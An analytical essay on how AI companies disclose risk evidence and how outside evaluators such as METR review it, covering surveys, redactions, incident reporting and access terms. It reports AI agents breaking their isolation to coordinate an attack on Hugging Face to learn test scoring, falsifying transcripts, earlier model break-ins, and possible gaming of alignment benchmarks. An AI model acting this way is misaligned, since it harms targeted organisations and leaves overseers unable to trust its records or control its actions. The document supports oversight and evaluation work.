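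A company could instead ask its readers. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or put it into products, and 56 people who work in or advise on AI policy. The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of transparency, including source citations, confidence indicators, privacy policies and independent audits, and said whether a tool they used offered each one. The researchers also held a focus group with users.

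Users, builders and policymakers wanted much the same from transparency, above all accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The difference between users and builders is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the smaller difference between builders and policymakers could easily be. Smith and colleagues recruited most of the policymakers through their own contacts, so that group may be unusually well informed.

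The study measures unmet need with a simple subtraction:

gap = importance (rescaled to 0–100) − percentage who say the feature is available

The percentage leaves out everyone who answered "unsure", which can make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose users rate independent audits at 80, and 60 of the 250 say their tool has them, 60 say it doesn't and 130 don't know. Availability is then 50% and the gap is 30 points. If the researchers divided the 60 who said yes by all 250 users, availability would be 24% and the gap 56 points. An audit does little for users who don't know about it, even if the company has published it.

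None of the 13 features covers the options a company rejected or the harmless requests its safeguards block, so the survey can't show how many people want that information. It does suggest that a longer system card would mostly help readers who are already best served. Smith and colleagues found that priorities changed with the situation, and they recommend several forms of disclosure instead of one standard document. A company could notify users when a filter fires, give business customers a block rate for their field, and publish the full results for researchers.

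### Reasons to withhold evidence

Bommasani and colleagues' report for California lists privacy, security, trade secrets, freedom of expression and delay as grounds for limiting disclosure. Each is a real problem in some cases, but there is usually a way to address it and still give outsiders some information.

The best evidence about a filter comes from real requests, but these can contain private information, such as a nurse's description of a patient. Instead of the requests, a company can publish totals for each field of work, as long as each group is large enough to hide individuals. Checking those totals is harder, because an evaluator who can't read the blocked requests has to take the company's word on whether they were harmful. The company could ask some users for permission to share their conversations, though those who agree may not be typical.

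Publishing the attacks that get past a filter would help attackers. If the company can fix the weakness, it can tell evaluators immediately and the public after the repair. Delaying publication helps less with descriptions of how a company monitors its own models. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the details and the public a summary, which suits these descriptions better. The summary could include how often the monitoring caught a planted problem.

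Trade secrets cause the most trouble because a company's most valuable information can also be the best evidence about risk. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters quotes a person familiar with past dealings who says disputes over such material have been a main sticking point between evaluators and AI companies. Sometimes a paraphrase is enough to give readers the meaning without releasing text that a rival could train on. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from its agents' reasoning in one report, and METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases.

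When a company removes more than wording, an evaluator can at least report how much the removal matters. METR does this in a statement at the top of its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the text pointed out. An evaluator has to see the missing material to make such a statement. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could compare them.

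Freedom of expression limits what a government can force a company to say, as the court decision in favour of X suggests, but a company can still explain itself voluntarily.

Reports tied to a launch can cause delay, which is a fair objection to them, but scheduled reports can arrive too late to warn anyone about a model while it is new. METR's review of the automated-research risk from Anthropic's July models appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered, and Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 in the meantime. A review that late can still show whether the company judged well.

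A company that discloses its mistakes can also look worse than one that doesn't. When Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters, the result was a headline about 133 million unfiltered chats. A rival that never checked its filters would have had nothing to disclose, and so would have avoided such a headline. If two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one reports nine while the other reports one, the more honest company appears nine times as dangerous.

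The remedy is to give all companies the same duty to report. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of Congress, told The Indian Express that he believed OpenAI's July incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because such reports are still voluntary (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). California does require companies to report some incidents, but only to officials. METR has proposed that companies log cases where agents clearly violate their developers' intentions and submit the most serious to a deeper investigation, The Decoder reports.

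An equal duty to disclose incidents still rewards companies that don't look hard, because they find fewer to report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered a fourth break-in by its models after a July search had found three. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases as serious. When a company reports the size of its search along with the number of incidents, readers can tell whether a low count followed a thorough search.

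### Should evidence come before verification?

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. Much of the debate about outside evaluators assumes that they will verify companies' claims, which Cotra considers premature, at least for this risk. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

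Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports Cotra's point. It states in a heading that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the company's models. An evaluator could examine the arguments for this, but there is no agreed test that the models could fail. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra warns that training may just have taught the models to do well on them.

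Cotra therefore wants companies and evaluators to produce much more concrete evidence first. An evaluator would work like a scientist, forming hypotheses about a risk and looking for ways to test them, instead of ticking off a company's list. It would also practise evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind its conclusions. Readers would have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could make their own judgement about what the evidence meant. She expects three benefits:

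- Companies would learn from each other. Private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward, so researchers rely on rivals' public reports, which are seldom detailed enough to copy a safety method from.
- Scientists outside the companies could help to set standards. They could be harmed by a loss of control but would gain much less than employees do from moving fast, so Cotra expects them to strike a very different balance between safety and speed.
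- Readers could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator published only a verdict, nobody could tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one.

The last benefit is the most convincing, and METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report illustrates it. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it completely. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model couldn't automate the research. If METR had published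 only a one-line verdict, readers wouldn't have learned that Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence.

The argument has limits, because many claims that matter for deployment trade-offs are specific enough to check today. An evaluator can find out whether a filter ran on all traffic, whether a training run started on the stated date, or whether staff kept to a 14-day wait. Checking what a company did in these cases doesn't require a mature science of misalignment. Cotra does think verification is valuable, so her order of priorities applies best to broad claims like "the risk is low".

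More evidence can also do harm. One company may learn a monitoring technique from a report that also shows another company its rivals are pulling ahead. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's finding that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic persuaded many readers that powerful AI would arrive sooner. That belief could strengthen the case for a slowdown or push competitors to hurry. Outside scientists aren't neutral, and a patient waiting for a treatment might want a faster pace than either those scientists or the company would choose.

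A large body of evidence is useful only to people with the time and skill to read it. Even METR struggled to work through the evidence when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents.

### What evaluators could see

METR had very different access in three of its 2026 engagements. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The other two engagements covered sections of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the argument that Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came from a much deeper study.

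| Subject | What the evaluators saw | The company's control over publication | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (August) | Six days on site; over 70,000 messages and files; about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI set the scope and could redact anything non-public | Some figures, and all but thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning |
| Misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else | Anthropic could redact any part or veto the whole review | Nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
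| Automated research (November) | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had | Findings important to METR's conclusions, including an analysis of bottlenecks in the accompanying study |

### A review of the document alone

Jurkovic and colleagues call their misalignment review relatively lightweight. Evaluators who see only a company's report can find gaps in its argument, but they have to accept its facts. If the company has overlooked some of its own records, the report will look just as complete.

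Anthropic's July search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and the transcripts included the fourth incident. Having to hand over the raw records was enough to make the company check them more thoroughly, before METR had read any of the material.

The veto is a separate weakness because it affects what readers can infer from published reviews in general. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the draft, and there is no reason to doubt them. But suppose a company commissions four reviews, two of them critical, and blocks the critical ones. The public then sees only the two favourable reviews, even though both are honest. To prevent this, a company could announce every review when it starts, so that outsiders would notice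 if one never appeared.

### A review with internal data

The access METR received for the automated-research review changed its view. Its staff hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up, thezvi reports, and Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The study estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The internal models made it hard to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, though someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

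In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement matters even though both consider the risk low, because such a threshold is meant to trigger action before the danger is high. Cotra went further. After she read her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy, it looked to her as if the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed, though she was writing in November and the review covered models from July.

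METR found no bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on how much time is left to prepare. Anthropic may have had a good reason, since a list of what slows its research would help rivals plan their own. The study still falls short of Cotra's standard on this question, because readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of the evidence. Anthropic could give the unredacted analysis to a second evaluator and let it publish whether it agrees with METR. That would test whether METR read the evidence correctly without revealing more to rivals.

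### An investigation on site

Cotra and a colleague from METR, along with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In July, after OpenAI's first account, The Decoder had reported that the agents broke in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This finding is useful for preventing another attack, because locking away the answers might not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

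The first visit was to last only two days. In its draft reports, METR then questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and noted that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts. An evaluator that describes the gaps in its evidence can sometimes get them filled, at least when the company cooperates.

OpenAI also limited the scope of METR's review to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from the final week. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The Indian Express reports that the agents' hacking went on for two months. OpenAI's separate 38-page account covers the whole period, but in less depth than METR's 91 pages. Readers therefore have an independent account of how the agents behaved at the end, but must rely mostly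 on OpenAI for how the problem began and whether it has been solved.

There was also so much evidence that METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, using models similar to those in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and was "very credulous". The rogue agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, on a small scale. An evaluator of AI agents may therefore need copies of the records that the agents can't alter, as well as permission to read them. Wijk's experience is also a reason to be cautious about a section of Anthropic's August report in which Claude reviews the company's misalignment assessment. Claude might catch a faulty inference, but a review by one of the company's own models isn't independent.

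Cotra acknowledges that METR didn't publish its prompts or code, but thinks that a careful reader's interpretation of the report would be "about as good as mine". This overestimates what a reader can judge, because METR chose thirty excerpts from more than a thousand very long transcripts, and anyone testing a different explanation would need the rest. The report does show readers how METR reached its conclusions and where it was unsure, which is far more than they would learn from a verdict alone.

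### Who chooses the evaluators?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the investigation. It still depends on companies because it can do this work only if they let it in, and it is unusually frank about how this affects its reporting. In a footnote in the Hugging Face report, METR says the investigators worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. That worry influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

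Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR then proposed terms of its own on 14 October, including private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced three levels of access:

1. Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report on these terms.
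2. Evaluators at the second level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them in public.
3. Evaluators at the third level have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Only METR has reached this level, with a team of six who have company computers and office space.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. The veto at the first level conflicts with the freedom to publish. At the third level, METR can describe Anthropic's redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This improves on the terms of the misalignment review and gives Anthropic a reason not to redact something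 merely because it is embarrassing.

Even METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Access to architecture details would matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-6 Astra, where outsiders wanted to know whether the model's design had made its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's terms may be broader here. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that let them see source code when an evaluation needs it. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of a September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators access like an employee's.

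Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that a monitor could detect any reasoning behind such behaviour. These claims are more specific than "the risk is low", so verification and new evidence may develop together instead of in the order Cotra proposes. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

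Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where supervisors place examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. The numbers support Krell. Six people each reading 100 transcripts every working day would read about 150,000 a year, or one in 3,200 of the transcripts that Anthropic searched for break-ins. If those were a random sample and contained no incident, the full set could still contain about 9,600 incidents by the 3/n rule. Evaluators can do much better by searching for suspicious cases, but then they rely on software that may miss some or, as Wijk found, accept what the transcripts claim without checking it.

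A more basic problem with the comparison is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, while a bank can't choose its supervisor or dismiss its examiners. As an internal check, Anthropic's policy lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a risk report, but thezvi reports that the trust had not done so when the August report came out. Illinois will require an auditor with no financial interest in the developer, but the developer will still hire the auditor. If a public body assigned evaluators from an approved list and a levy on all developers paid for them, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without risking its next invitation. Developers would lose some control over who sees their secrets, so the approved evaluators would need strict rules on confidentiality and on working for competitors.

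METR's reviews have dealt mainly with danger, but an evaluator with this kind of access could also check the rest of a deployment trade-off. A company's internal documents should show which filters it tested, which release dates it considered and why it rejected them. But people often state the reasons for a decision only in meetings. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An evaluator might therefore know why a company released a model but be able to tell the public only that the company wouldn't confirm the reason.
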